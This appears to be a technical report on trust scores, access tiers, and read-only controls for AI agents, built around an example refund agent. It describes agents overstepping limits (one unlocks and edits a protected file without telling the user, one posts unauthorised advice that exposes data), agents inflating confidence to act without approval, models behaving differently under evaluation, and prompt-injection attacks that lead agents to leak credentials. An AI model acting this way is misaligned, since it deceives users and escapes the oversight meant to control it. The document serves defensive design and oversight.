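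Other tests give different rates for the same models. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports a 3.7% success rate against Opus 5 without auto mode, about 40 times the average in the Trajectory Labs evaluation. For Sol, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports a rate of 3.77% in OpenAI's own tests of hidden instructions, while Schneier reports 20.0% within 15 attempts. Anyone who bases a trust score on one of these figures should record which test produced the figure and whether it counts single or repeated attempts.

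The 4% limit also doesn't cover attacks unlike the 72 that Trajectory Labs tried. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, an outside researcher reported attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode in August 2026 that succeeded in three or four of five runs. Five runs are too few to estimate a success rate, but they are enough to show that some attacks can succeed.

### Counting the wrong cases

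A test counts toward the limit on a failure rate only if that failure could have occurred in it. Suppose the retailer runs 500 simulated tickets without a failure, and 60 of them contain planted instructions. The 3/n rule gives a limit of 0.6% for all 500, but only those 60 test for prompt injection, so the limit for those attacks is about 5%.

*Bounded Loops* (2026) describes a mistake of this kind. The researchers tested a checker on 271 deliberately altered cases, and it accepted no defective ones. They first reported that the true rate of such errors was at most 1.4%. An outside reviewer pointed out that only 209 of the cases were defective, which raised the limit to 1.8%.

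Grading errors distort the rate too. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives the relationship between the failure rate a grader reports and the true one:

reported rate = p × (share of failures caught) + (1 − p) × (share of good runs wrongly flagged)

If an agent fails 1% of the time, and its grader catches 80% of failures but wrongly flags 2% of good runs, the reported failure rate is about 2.8%, mostly from false alarms. A grader that raises no false alarms but misses a fifth of failures understates the rate instead. With that grader, 300 tests with no flagged failures rule out only failure rates above 1.25%, whereas a perfect grader would rule out rates above 1%.

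Scores based on live work have another weakness when people review the agent's actions. Taneja and Weber point out that if a reviewer stops the bad actions, the approved ones are evidence about the reviewer as much as the agent. The retailer's staff might reject every suspicious refund for six months, so the list of completed refunds would contain none. That list provides little evidence of what the agent would do without review, and Taneja and Weber know of no way to work this out from the approval record alone.

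### Weighted scores and the safety floor

A failure rate describes one kind of behaviour. Many organisations also care whether the agent finishes its tasks, behaves predictably and avoids waste, so they combine several measures into one trust score. In *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes a scheme that scores each agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions.

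| Measure | Weight | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25% | Completing tasks correctly |
| Safety | 20% | Respecting boundaries and using only permitted tools |
| Consistency | 20% | Using tools in a predictable pattern |
| Compliance | 20% | Reasoning before acting and following guardrails |
| Efficiency | 15% | Avoiding needless retries and wasted resources |

Suppose the refund agent scores 98 for accuracy, 60 for safety and 95 for each of the others. Its trust score is 24.5 + 12 + 19 + 19 + 14.25 = 88.75. AWS links score ranges to access tiers, and 88.75 falls in the range it calls "Trusted", despite the poor safety score. Even an agent that scored zero for safety and 100 for everything else would be "Trusted", with a trust score of 80.

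This happens because a weighted average lets a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another. That is reasonable for accuracy and efficiency, since a retailer may accept a slower agent that makes fewer mistakes. It makes less sense for safety, because quick replies don't make up for leaking a customer's bank details.

AWS therefore sets a separate minimum for the safety score, and an agent that falls below it loses access whatever its average. The safety score is also limited by how often operators reject the agent's proposed actions. If they reject 30%, the score can't exceed 70. AWS leaves the minimum to the organisation, but only a minimum above 70 would exclude an agent with a safety score of 70 and full marks elsewhere, because its average would be 94, which is in the highest range.

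The 50-action window is another weakness. Fifty clean actions can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 6%, and an agent that fails once in every hundred actions has a 61% chance of a clean window. Most of those actions may also be harmless. If only five were refunds, a clean window couldn't rule out a 45% failure rate on refunds. A short window makes the score respond faster when an agent gets worse, so the retailer could keep it as an alarm and use a much longer record to justify wider access.

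AWS adds two checks whose results are not averaged into the score. Before releasing a new version of an agent, the system runs adversarial tests, and a single unauthorised tool call blocks the release. It also inserts artificial cases with known correct behaviour into live traffic and compares the agent's tool calls with the expected ones. These cases can include situations that rarely arise with ordinary customers. AWS offers its weights as a starting template and does not explain how it derived them. An organisation that raised the safety weight to 40% would get a different ranking of its agents from the same data.

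Srivastava rejects combined scores. Under R-BED, an organisation writes down each claim it relies on, such as "no refund above the limit goes through", and marks it as supported, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. A claim about a failure rate counts as supported only if the upper limit estimated from the tests, rather than the observed rate, is within the tolerance set beforehand.

In an invented example, a refund agent reads notes containing planted instructions and attempts an oversized refund in three of 20 tests. This refutes the claim that a note can't override the refund policy. A check on the company's server blocks all 25 forced attempts, but the upper limit on its failure rate is still 13.7%, using a slightly stricter calculation than the 3/n rule. That exceeds the 10% tolerance, so the claim that the server blocks oversized refunds remains unresolved. After the company adds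 an independent authorisation service, none of 60 attempts gets through. The limit falls to 6.0%, and the claim is supported.

The result is a pilot on 5% of tickets rather than a full release, because nobody has yet shown that unauthorised refunds stay at zero in live conditions. An average would have hidden the fact that the agent still falls for planted notes, while the server stops the resulting payments. The disadvantage is extra work, because a program can look up a single number before every tool call, but someone has to decide what a list of claims implies. Srivastava has not yet tested whether R-BED leads to better decisions.

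### Scores for conduct and scores for exposure

The AWS score rates an agent's conduct. Other systems start with its exposure, which is how much damage it could do with its tools and data. *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes Know Your Agents, an open-source system that calculates both. The system classes exposure scores below 30 as low risk, 30 to 59 as medium, 60 to 84 as high, and 85 or more as critical.

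Under KYA's published weights, the refund agent starts with 5 points. Its tools for issuing refunds and editing customer records add 4 points each, write access adds 6, and financial data adds 20. If a person approves its actions, oversight adds no points and the agent scores 39 (medium). Having no human oversight adds 30 points, which raises the score to 69 (high). The full system has more factors, but this short version shows that the score can rise by 30 points without any change in the agent's behaviour.

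Some capabilities create more risk together than the sum of their separate risks. KYA multiplies the score by 1.5 when an agent both runs code and accepts input from users, because an attacker may be able to supply the code. In one of Quadri's examples, this raises the score from 63 to 94, moving the agent from high to critical. Multipliers like this changed the category of two of six example agents.

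KYA then adds up to 50 points for misconduct in live work, such as trying to use a tool outside the agent's assigned list. Points for each type of misconduct grow logarithmically with repetition, so ten attempts at the same forbidden tool add about 3.5 times as many points as one. An agent that misbehaves in several ways therefore looks worse than one that repeats a single mistake. That makes sense if one fault, such as a badly written instruction, causes the repeats, but ten wrong refunds still cost the retailer ten times as much as one.

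A third number measures trust in each agent. It starts at 50 and falls with each incident, by 3 for an out-of-scope tool call and by 10 for a data leak. The "blocked" level begins below 15, so an agent that only leaks data reaches it on the fourth leak, if it regains no points in between. KYA has other controls that can stop individual actions, but a retailer that relied on this number alone would react far too late.

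An agent's access sets its exposure score, and a record free of misconduct doesn't lower it. In the safety margin ratio that Shi and colleagues proposed, by contrast, greater trust can offset the same risk. The retailer can use the exposure score to identify which agents need the most testing and the tightest limits, but not to tell whether two agents with identical tools behave differently.

KYA's weights come from governance literature, attack tests and expert judgement. Quadri has not calibrated them against incidents and lists doing so as the most important future work. The difference between 59 and 60 may decide whether an agent gets extra review, but there is no evidence yet that an agent scoring 60 is more dangerous than one scoring 59.

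### Certificates before deployment

A new agent has no history on which to base a conduct score. Tuan and Sanyal propose a trust certificate that an agent must earn in simulation before it goes live. The certificate specifies what the agent may do, which subjects it may handle, which rules it must never break, and how independently it will act. From lowest to highest, the four levels of independence allow the agent to only make suggestions, propose plans, act within set limits, or act alone and report afterwards.

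More independent agents must take more tests and meet a higher pass mark because their mistakes can do more harm. A person can catch a bad suggestion before acting on it, but not a refund that the agent has already paid. Tuan and Sanyal state this principle but don't give a pass mark for each level of independence, and their implementation uses a single set of thresholds. The system approves an agent that passes at least 95% of tests, requires a person's approval for one that passes 80% to 95%, and blocks any agent that scores lower.

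A pass rate alone ignores the number of tests behind it. An agent that passes 19 of 20 tests and one that passes 950 of 1,000 both score 95%, but the first could have a true failure rate of up to 22%, compared with about 6% for the second. Srivastava's rule of comparing the upper limit of the failure rate with the tolerance would fix this. A pass rate also treats all failures alike, so the retailer's agent could pass 475 of 500 tests and be approved even if the other 25 were all refunds to fraudsters. A separate limit for each type of failure would fix that problem.

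A certificate is valid only for the exact combination of agent code, model and regulatory data that was tested. A new model version cancels it, and it expires after a set time.

The scheme is still mainly a proposal. No agent in the pilot reached 95%, and Tuan and Sanyal describe the thresholds as illustrative. The certificate also requires tests that cover at least 95% of the relevant regulations, nearly twice the coverage that the best method in the pilot achieved. Tuan founded the company that develops the platform, and the same author designed both the data behind the tests and the checklist used to judge them.

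To measure whether the tests could find known faults, the researchers also planted 25 errors in agents, such as a wrong reporting threshold or a missing regulation. Tests written from the regulations caught 40% of them, and the best of the three alternative methods caught 57%, a difference that could be due to chance. An agent with one of these faults therefore had a good chance of passing every test meant to expose it, in which case its certificate would have shown a clean result.

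## How access tiers are designed, and how agents move between them

Access tiers turn an agent's trust score into permissions by linking each range of scores to a set of things the agent may do. AWS scores agents from 0 to 100 and uses four tiers.

| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| T1: Probation | 0–40 | Read and list only, with two tools visible |
| T2: Supervised | 41–70 | Also write, with a person approving high-risk actions |
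| T3: Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| T4: Autonomous | 91–100 | Full access, audited only afterwards |

Every new agent starts at T1, whatever its test results. A refund agent that passed all 500 simulated tickets still can't issue a refund on its first day. Poor test results can keep an agent out of live work, but an agent can gain more access only by performing well in live work. Tuan and Sanyal's certificate instead sets an agent's independence before the agent has served a real customer.

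A gateway between the agent and its tools enforces the tier, checking the agent's current tier on every call. At T1, a rule forbids the agent to write, execute or delete, and a forbidding rule overrides any rules that permit the same action. Promotion removes the rule and demotion restores it. The gateway also leaves forbidden tools off the list the agent sees, so the agent is unlikely to request them.

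### Promotion, demotion and the release gate

AWS makes promotion slow and demotion immediate. To move up, an agent must keep its score above the promotion threshold for an entire window of 50 actions. It moves down as soon as its safety score falls below a set minimum or the system detects a prompt injection. A late promotion wastes some staff time, but a late demotion may mean more payments to a fraudster.

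The promotion threshold is five points above the bottom of the new tier. T3 starts at 71, so an agent needs 76 to enter it but stays there until its score falls below 71. Without this margin, an agent scoring around 71 could gain and lose the refund tool several times a day. If accuracy is the share of the 50 actions done correctly, each mistake takes half a point off the overall score, so about ten mistakes separate promotion from demotion. The margin also means that two agents that both score 73 can have different access, because one of them once reached 76.

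AWS's release gate runs adversarial tests whenever developers change an agent's prompt, configuration or tool definitions. The tests include prompt injections and requests to leak data, and a single unauthorised tool call blocks the new version.

The gate is strict, but how reliably it screens out unsafe agents depends on the number of cases. An agent that passes 30 adversarial cases could still fail almost 10% of similar ones. With 100 cases, an agent that fails 1% of the time would have a 63% chance of being blocked. Developers might be tempted to rerun the gate until the agent passes, which would defeat its purpose.

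AWS plants artificial cases in live traffic to check which tools the agent calls and in what order. The wording of the reply isn't checked, since two correct replies can use different words. The retailer could plant a ticket from an invented customer who wants a refund for an order that doesn't exist. The agent should look up the order, find nothing and reply without calling the refund tool.

If the safety score falls below the minimum, the system demotes the agent and redeploys the last version that passed the gate. Operators can also block every tool call with a single rule, which typically takes effect within seconds.

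An agent could get around its tier by delegating work to a more trusted agent. AWS therefore gives delegated work the lowest tier of any agent in the chain. If a T1 scheduling agent asks a T3 refund agent to pay a customer, the request gets T1 access and fails. But the rule only covers work the system recognises as delegated. If the scheduling agent writes "refund approved" in an order record and the refund agent reads it the next day, the system may have no chain to check.

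### The refund agent's first month

Suppose the retailer's agent handles 30 tickets a day with two tool calls each, scores 95 on every measure, and must keep a safety score of at least 80. It starts on a Monday at T1, looking up orders while staff issue the refunds. On Tuesday it completes a full window with a score above 46 and moves to T2, where it proposes refunds for a person to approve. If the window restarts at each tier, it reaches T3 on Wednesday and begins issuing refunds alone. It stays at T3 because an agent needs a score of 96 to enter T4, even though that tier starts at 91.

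Three days is very little time to decide whether to trust an agent with money. A busy agent gets through a window of 50 actions in less than a day. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI systems, counts work cycles instead of actions. It recommends at least three cycles before the first promotion, five before the second and eight before the third. If the retailer treated each week as a cycle, the agent would need eight weeks to reach the third tier.

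On the 17th, the supplier updates the model. The retailer's prompt, configuration and tool definitions stay the same, so nothing triggers the release gate. The new model is more likely to use logins it finds in order records, and its safety score drops from 95 to 65 over the next day. Its overall score falls only to 89, which is still in the T3 range, but T3 also requires a safety score of at least 80. The agent returns to T2 as soon as its safety score falls below that minimum.

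Redeploying the last approved version restores the old prompt and tools, but it restores the old model only if the configuration names a specific model version that the supplier still runs. For promotion back to T3, AWS's rule mentions only the overall score, and the agent's 89 is well above the 76 needed. The retailer should also require a safety score above the minimum for promotion. Otherwise, the agent could be issuing refunds on its own again within a day.

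The agent ends the month at T2. That may be normal, since AWS tells public-sector customers that most live systems spend a long time under supervision, but it gives no figures.

### Retesting after a change

After the model update, the retailer's test results and live records are still accurate, but they describe a model that no longer runs. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) distinguishes between valid evidence, which is genuine and current, and applicable evidence, which assumed conditions that still hold. An agent's access should rest only on evidence that is both valid and applicable, so an agent doesn't automatically keep its access when its model, prompt, tools or memory change.

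Evidence can also stop applying when conditions change, even if the agent stays the same. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent whose tests assumed normal market conditions. A severe disruption could justify lowering its trading limits or requiring approval. For the retailer, the equivalent might be a wave of organised refund fraud, or a new returns policy that the test tickets didn't cover.

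Retesting everything after each change would take a lot of work. Shajari's system records which evidence each permission depends on, so it can reconsider only the permissions that a change affects. The refund test results might still be valid after a new email template, but a new model makes nearly all of them uncertain. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, automates part of this by replaying a fixed set of tests and demoting the agent if a measure crosses its threshold, for example after a model upgrade.

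Demotion can also come too late for actions already in a queue. Suppose the agent approves a refund on Friday, the payment system schedules it for Monday, and the retailer demotes the agent on Saturday. Shajari assigns the agent's authority a number that increases whenever that authority changes. The payment software compares the number at the time of approval with the current one and rejects the refund if they differ. Shajari has tested this in simulated trading scenarios, but not in other fields.

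### What a tier attaches to

AWS assigns its tier to the whole agent. The framework in Cloud Security Alliance's *Every RSAC Keynote Asked the Same Five Questions* does the same, ranking agents from Intern to Principal. Its promotion gates cover business value as well as performance, security and past incidents, so an agent that is safe but not useful is not promoted.

Whole-agent tiers are easy to enforce and to explain to an auditor. They also suit problems with a common cause. All the refund agent's abilities depend on one model, so an update that makes it mishandle customer records may make it mishandle refunds too, and one demotion restricts its access to both. But the score mostly reflects whatever the agent does most often, so an agent may gain permission to issue refunds mainly by looking up orders.

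Giving an agent a separate tier for each skill bases its access on more relevant evidence. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes four stages for each skill: the agent observes, drafts in isolation, produces drafts that take effect once a person approves them, and finally acts alone. The first promotion needs only a person's authorisation after a period of observation. Later promotions depend on the agent's correction rate, the share of its outputs that a person had to correct. This rate must be below a set limit and lower than it was three evaluation windows earlier. If the organisation has a validated way of scoring quality, enough outputs must also reach an acceptable score. A person must then authorise the promotion. Demotion is automatic when corrections rise too far or the agent meets work too unlike what it has seen before.

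Taken literally, the rule prevents an agent with no corrections in either window from being promoted, because the agent hasn't improved. The retailer could fix this by waiving the improvement test for agents below a certain correction rate. Weber and Taneja's pilot measured the quality of the system's advice, not whether the promotion rule chose the right agents.

Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *The Agentic Company OS*, also set trust separately for each skill. Their levels are shadow (drafting only), assist (a person approves each draft), autonomous-sampled (a person checks a sample) and full (audited afterwards). The same sales agent might be at the full level for assessing new leads but at the shadow level for contract negotiations. Only a person can raise a level, though a fixed program may lower one after a severe setback. No language model may edit the levels, which are stored in a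 version-controlled file that records every change. This is a position paper, and the design is untested. Larsen and Moghaddam also note that the check applies to the skill, not to what the agent does with it. An agent trusted to send emails could still send the wrong data.

The main drawback of skill tiers is that each skill has less evidence behind it. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% takes 59 clean runs in a row. If customers ask the agent to change a delivery address once a week, it would need more than a year to complete that many. But skill tiers can make demotion more precise. The network-operations design in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) demotes an agent only for the category of incident in which it has been failing, so the agent can keep working on the others.

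Even a single skill covers actions with very different consequences, such as refunding $20 and refunding $900. Shi and colleagues therefore rate each action separately. The risk in their safety margin ratio is the highest of three ratings:

R_P = max(confidentiality, irreversibility, reach)

Confidentiality measures how sensitive the data is, irreversibility measures how hard the action is to undo, and reach measures how many people or systems the action could affect. The formula takes the highest of the three scores, so a low score can't offset a high one. Looking up a customer's bank details might score 0.8 for confidentiality and 0.1 for each of the other two. The average would be about 0.33, but the formula gives 0.8. AWS's tiers, by contrast, rank reading lowest, however sensitive the data is.

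The trust side of the ratio multiplies five factors. Trust in the agent's information depends on where the information came from, how certain the model is, and whether the model reaches the same conclusion repeatedly. Trust in the agent's plan depends on the source of the tool and the safety of what the tool is likely to return. Because the factors are multiplied, one low score sharply reduces the trust value, but the value can also be mediocre when every score is good. Five factors of 0.9 give only 0.59, so an organisation has to account for the number of factors when it sets its thresholds.

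Shi and colleagues apply a version of the formula to an incident from December 2025. Users had asked the agent on the Doubao AI Phone to buy tickets in flash sales. It tapped the screen so fast that services including WeChat and Alipay reportedly took it for a bot and froze the users' accounts. The agent had permission to tap the screen, and the request was legitimate. Shi and colleagues rate trust in the agent's rapid tapping at 0.2, which lowers the ratio to 0.2, below their threshold of 1.2. The example shows how the formula could express the problem, but because they chose these values after the event, it doesn't show that the formula would have caught it.

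*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), also argues for stricter limits on actions that are hard to undo, such as trades, database deletions and emails to outsiders. Drafting an email or flagging a database entry is easier to undo.

An organisation can combine all three approaches. The retailer could demote the whole agent after a model update, promote it skill by skill, and require approval for any refund above $500. The agent would then need permission at all three levels before it could act alone.

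### How quickly access should fall

Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, tested what happens when an agent loses access quickly and regains it slowly. Their policy calculates a readiness score at regular intervals:

score = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

Each input runs from 0 to 1. Cutoffs at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 divide the score into six levels of authority, numbered 0 to 5. An agent with trust of 0.7, stability of 0.8 and risk of 0.2 scores 0.55, which puts it at level 3.

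To rise one level, an agent must score at least 0.05 above the top of its current level three times in a row. The agent in the example would need three consecutive scores of 0.70 or more to reach level 4. If an agent's score falls by more than 0.10 in one interval, it immediately drops to the level that matches its new score. Otherwise, it stays at its current level. No agent can be promoted to level 5, because that would take a score of 0.85, and perfect trust and stability with zero risk give only 0.80.

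Shihab and colleagues ran the policy on 100 simulated histories in which an agent's condition worsened and later recovered. They compared it with a symmetric rule, which required three readings in a row for demotion as well as promotion. When conditions worsened suddenly, the policy cut access immediately, two intervals before the symmetric rule. Once conditions began to recover, it took an average of 10.7 intervals to first raise access again, compared with 17.1 under the symmetric rule. But 55.5% of its promotions during recovery came while trust was still below 0.60, compared with 48.0% under the symmetric rule.

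The results were very different when the same decline was gradual. The table shows how many of the 20 intervals of poor conditions the agent spent with more authority than its score supported.

| How the decline arrived | Fast-demotion policy | Symmetric rule |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.8 | 9.8 |
| Over 5 intervals | 18.9 | 10.1 |
| Over 10 intervals | 18.2 | 10.3 |
| Over 20 intervals | 15.9 | 9.9 |

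The policy responds to how fast the score falls, not how low it gets. If the refund agent's score drops from 0.55 to 0.24 in one step, the agent goes from level 3 to level 1, but if the score falls by 0.03 a day for ten days, the agent stays at level 3. In the two slowest declines, the policy did not reduce access in any of the 100 histories, and it did slightly worse than a rule that never changed the level.

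Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a second trigger based on the score itself, though they haven't tested one. AWS's tiers already have such a trigger, which removes an agent from its tier when its score reaches the bottom of the range. A sensible design would use both triggers, since an average over 50 actions can be slow to reflect a sudden failure.

An agent's history also matters, perhaps more than it should. In one case, two simulated agents ended with identical trust, stability and risk, but one was at level 0 and the other at level 3 because of where they had started. A manager who saw only the levels would wrongly conclude that one agent was in much better condition than the other.

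The inputs were random numbers and no language model took part, so these results describe the arithmetic of the rule, not how agents behave. The six levels also carry no concrete permissions. An organisation adopting the policy would still have to decide what each level allows and how to measure trust.

### Small tasks and large ones

All these schemes rely on an agent's past conduct to predict what it will do with more access. The main objection is that good conduct on small tasks is weak evidence of good conduct on large ones. An agent that can only read orders can't make a wrong payment, so its clean record isn't evidence of how it would handle payments. Large refunds also attract more determined fraudsters than small ones and may involve more complicated disputes. A model might even behave differently because it detects that the stakes have changed. Tomašev and colleagues cite research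 in which models adjusted their behaviour during evaluations, and warn that good conduct there may not carry over to deployment.

Separate tiers for each skill address part of this objection, because order lookups no longer count towards refunds. But a record of $20 refunds may still be a poor guide to $900 ones. The retailer could treat large refunds as a separate skill, but it would then have far fewer cases to judge by. If it issues 1,000 refunds a month and 2% are for more than $500, it gets 20 large refunds a month. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% would take about three months without a mistake, and ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 15 months. The supplier may well replace the model before then, and the count would have to start again.

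The other common reply is to require human sign-off. A manager may know things that aren't in the record, such as that a sales period is approaching or that the bank can't recall payments. But if the manager sees only the same clean record, signing off makes the manager accountable without adding evidence about large refunds.

The record may also be misleading. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate can mean either a competent agent or a reviewer who has stopped checking. They recommend planting known errors from time to time to see whether the reviewer notices. *HAIF* allows any team member to demote an agent without formal approval, and requires demotion when the team no longer has the capacity to check its work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) has a five-tier scheme in which a system that requires human approval reaches tier T2 only if the approval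 log shows that people assess the requests rather than just click "approve".

Neither reply fully answers the objection, and some designs don't rely on either for the most serious actions. Larsen and Moghaddam require approval for legal commitments, hiring decisions and refunds above a threshold, however much trust the agent has earned. They accept that a good record can't justify letting an agent act alone when the action is too rare or a mistake would be too damaging. The retailer can still learn how the agent handles large refunds by including hundreds of them in a stress test, where mistakes lose no money. That evidence is useful only if the agent behaves in the test as it would with real money.

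### Agents that report their own confidence

Another way to handle unfamiliar tasks is to ask the agent how confident it is. For example, the agent might act alone if it reports at least 90% confidence and otherwise wait for a person. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* that this arrangement has a built-in limit.

Their proof assumes that approval depends on the agent's reported confidence, that the overseer can't observe the agent's true chance of success, and that for some tasks the best action's true chance of success is below the threshold. Under these conditions, no agent can always choose the most helpful action, report its confidence accurately, and act without approval. Suppose the best response to a complicated ticket is a refund with a 70% chance of being correct. If the agent proposes the refund and accurately reports 70%, the 90% threshold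 stops it from acting alone. It can act without approval only by exaggerating its confidence or choosing a safer, less useful action, such as sending a standard apology.

This becomes a practical problem when training rewards an agent both for accurate confidence and for acting alone. Under a standard scoring rule, the penalty for exaggerating is the square of the exaggeration, so reporting 90% instead of 70% brings a penalty of 0.2² = 0.04. If the two goals have equal weight, the agent gains from this exaggeration whenever acting alone is worth more than 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Small exaggerations are hard to detect. By the paper's formula, detecting a gap of 20 percentage points with error rates of 5% takes about 150 graded actions, but detecting a gap of 5 points takes about 2,400.

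An overseer who knows how strongly the agent is rewarded for acting alone can compensate by raising the threshold. In this example, if acting alone is worth 0.04, a threshold of 90% lets through the actions with a true chance of at least 70%. If it is worth more than 0.09, even a threshold of 100% lets through some actions with a true chance below 70%.

Lovén and colleagues tested the effect with the small open model Qwen-2.5-7B. They generated up to 32 answers to each of 100 questions and, for each question, selected the one with the highest payoff for accurate confidence and for clearing the threshold. When clearing the threshold had four times the weight of accuracy, the error in the selected answers' confidence was 41% higher than when it had no weight. On questions the model usually got wrong, the selected answers' confidence clustered just above a 70% threshold. Two other models gave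 similar results. However, the researchers built the incentive into the selection and measured confidence from the model's word probabilities rather than from the confidence it stated. The experiment therefore shows the effect of such an incentive but doesn't measure how often agents in use exaggerate.

The theorem doesn't rule out earned access in general. A tier based on checked outcomes doesn't depend on the agent's self-assessment, but the theorem is a bigger problem for Shi and colleagues' formula because it counts the model's certainty as a trust factor. Lovén and colleagues suggest having a separate model estimate the chance of success, trained only for accuracy and with no reward for letting the agent act. Another option is to require the agent to hand tasks below the threshold to a competent person. Under either option the agent is no longer fully autonomous, and the separate model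 has to be accurate near the threshold, where even small errors let risky actions through.

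## What read-only access prevents and what it leaves open

Access-tier schemes such as AWS's start an agent in read-only mode, where it can look at data but can't change it. This prevents the refund agent from paying a fraudster, deleting a customer's history or editing the wrong account. The agent can still show one customer's details to another, give staff bad advice, combine documents meant for different audiences, or read hidden instructions. How reliably read-only mode prevents changes depends on where the organisation enforces the restriction.

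### Three places to enforce it

A read-only rule is weakest when it is only an instruction to the model, such as "do not change any orders", because nothing enforces it. One agent that Lim and Neo audited broke such a rule by unlocking and editing a protected file. It never told the user, who would have gone on believing that the file was locked.

Agents often do respect such limits. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), coding agents with a one-page rules file rarely tried to cross the boundaries set up for the test, so the test couldn't show whether the file had any effect. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) found that instructions fall into two distinct groups by how well coding agents follow them, so an average compliance rate is a poor guide to whether an agent will obey a particular rule.

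A stronger method is to give the agent no tools that write, but this works only if the remaining tools do nothing beyond what is in their descriptions. Under a common standard for connecting agents to tools, developers can label a tool as read-only. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind the standard, treats the label as a hint that software shouldn't rely on unless it trusts the server providing the tool. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) examined the labels on 98,291 tools. At least 52.8% were labeled read-only, or 26.0% excluding one dominant publisher, but the study recorded what developers had declared, not what their code did. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) advises companies not to trust tool descriptions by default. A tool called "look up order" might also reset the deadline for returns, and the retailer would have to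 inspect its code or try it on a copy of the database to find out.

The strongest way to enforce read-only access is to use credentials or an operating system that refuse writes. If the agent's database login can only read, an attempt to change an order fails whichever tool the agent uses. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes a similar mode for the coding agent Codex, in which Codex can inspect files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. The operating system enforces the sandbox's limits on Codex and any program it starts. The user can also block Codex from reading particular files, such as those containing passwords.

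Read-only access fails if the agent can change its own permissions or find a login with more permissions. The agent that unlocked the protected file could do so because its account was allowed to remove the lock. In another of Lim and Neo's sessions, the system blocked every write to the file, so it stayed unchanged. The agent made an edited copy elsewhere and told the user.

### Disclosure and bad advice

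An agent that can read everything often has to decide who may see what, and models do this badly. In *Privacy Conductor*, Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) had six models label 105 invented documents, most of them from a medical clinic. The models identified how sensitive a document was in 78–86% of cases, but the worst configuration listed the permitted recipients correctly in only 23%. Repeating the same request five times changed between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 access decisions. On 214 cases drawn from court rulings about US health privacy, the most accurate configuration was right 87.8% of the time but allowed 11 of the 20 disclosures that the law prohibits.

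Thornton and colleagues recommend that accountable staff write the access rules and that an ordinary program apply them before the model reads anything. The agent then has exactly the permissions of the person it is serving. When a customer asks a retailer's agent about an order, the program supplies only that customer's records, so the agent can't reveal another customer's address. The program still depends on the records being labeled correctly, and it doesn't control what the agent does with documents it was allowed to read.

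The problem is harder when the person asking isn't the person receiving the answer. An employee may be allowed to read both fraud notes and supplier prices, then ask the agent to draft a reply to a customer, who should see neither. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin et al., 2026) tested nine models on 125 simulated office tasks of this kind. Each task normally mixed four pieces of information the recipient needed with four the recipient shouldn't see.

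Even with nobody attacking them, the models disclosed at least one sensitive item in between 15.8% (DeepSeek-R1) and 50.9% (Grok-3) of tasks. DeepSeek-R1 also passed on only 53.1% of the information the recipient needed, while Grok-3 passed on 95.0%. Agents leaked more when writing to a superior than to junior staff. The exact rates matter less than the pattern, because these are older models and the grader was a model that agreed with people 83–91% of the time. The retailer could reduce the risk by giving the drafting agent only the information each customer is allowed to see.

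An agent's bad advice can do damage even in systems the agent can't access. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* describes an incident at Meta in March 2026. An employee asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used an agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer without permission. Acting on that answer exposed a large amount of data to engineers who weren't authorised to see it, for more than two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating but said that nobody had mishandled user data. The agent could post messages, so it wasn't strictly read-only, but the same advice in a private chat could have led to the same exposure. If the refund agent wrongly tells staff that a customer qualifies for $900, its read-only login won't stop them from paying.

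### Reading plus a way out

An agent that can read private data and send anything to the outside world can leak that data, and an attacker can cause the leak by influencing what the agent sends. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The refund agent's job requires the first two, because it reads customer records and messages written by strangers. Its protection against data theft therefore depends heavily on whether it can communicate externally.

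Until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, Meta's Agents Rule of Two limits an agent to at most two of three properties in a session: processing untrusted input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. A refund agent that only drafts replies for staff meets this rule. Letting it browse the web would break the rule, even with a read-only database login, because web requests can send data out. The rule is aimed at attacks, so it wouldn't have prevented the accidental disclosures in CI-Work.

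A 2026 test measured how often models leak data when all three conditions are present. It gave 30 models from nine developers a financial report to summarise and one tool, which could send messages. The report contained a secret credential and a planted request to forward it to an outside address. Of the models tested, 37% sent the credential when the request looked suspicious, and 73% did when it looked like routine company business.

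Only 27 of the models had results for both versions. Ten passed the suspicious version but leaked in the routine one, while only one did the reverse, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Seven passed both, including three of the six Anthropic models. An organisation that tests its agent only with crude attacks could therefore get a falsely reassuring result.

The 73% figure is the share of models that leaked, not how often a given model leaks. Each model appears to have had a single attempt, with one document and one planted request, and newer models have since replaced most of those tested. The test's developer, who also builds software for supervising agents, concluded that a person must always approve such actions. But removing the message tool would also have stopped the leak, because it was the agent's only route to the outside address.

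An agent can send out private data by opening a web page, because the site receives the requested address and the address can contain the data. This channel is harder to recognise than a message tool because opening a page seems like reading. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that this can happen in the background, for example when an agent loads an image. OpenAI's agents automatically open only addresses that a separate web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already found in public. For any other address, the agent has to try a different site or the user sees a warning.

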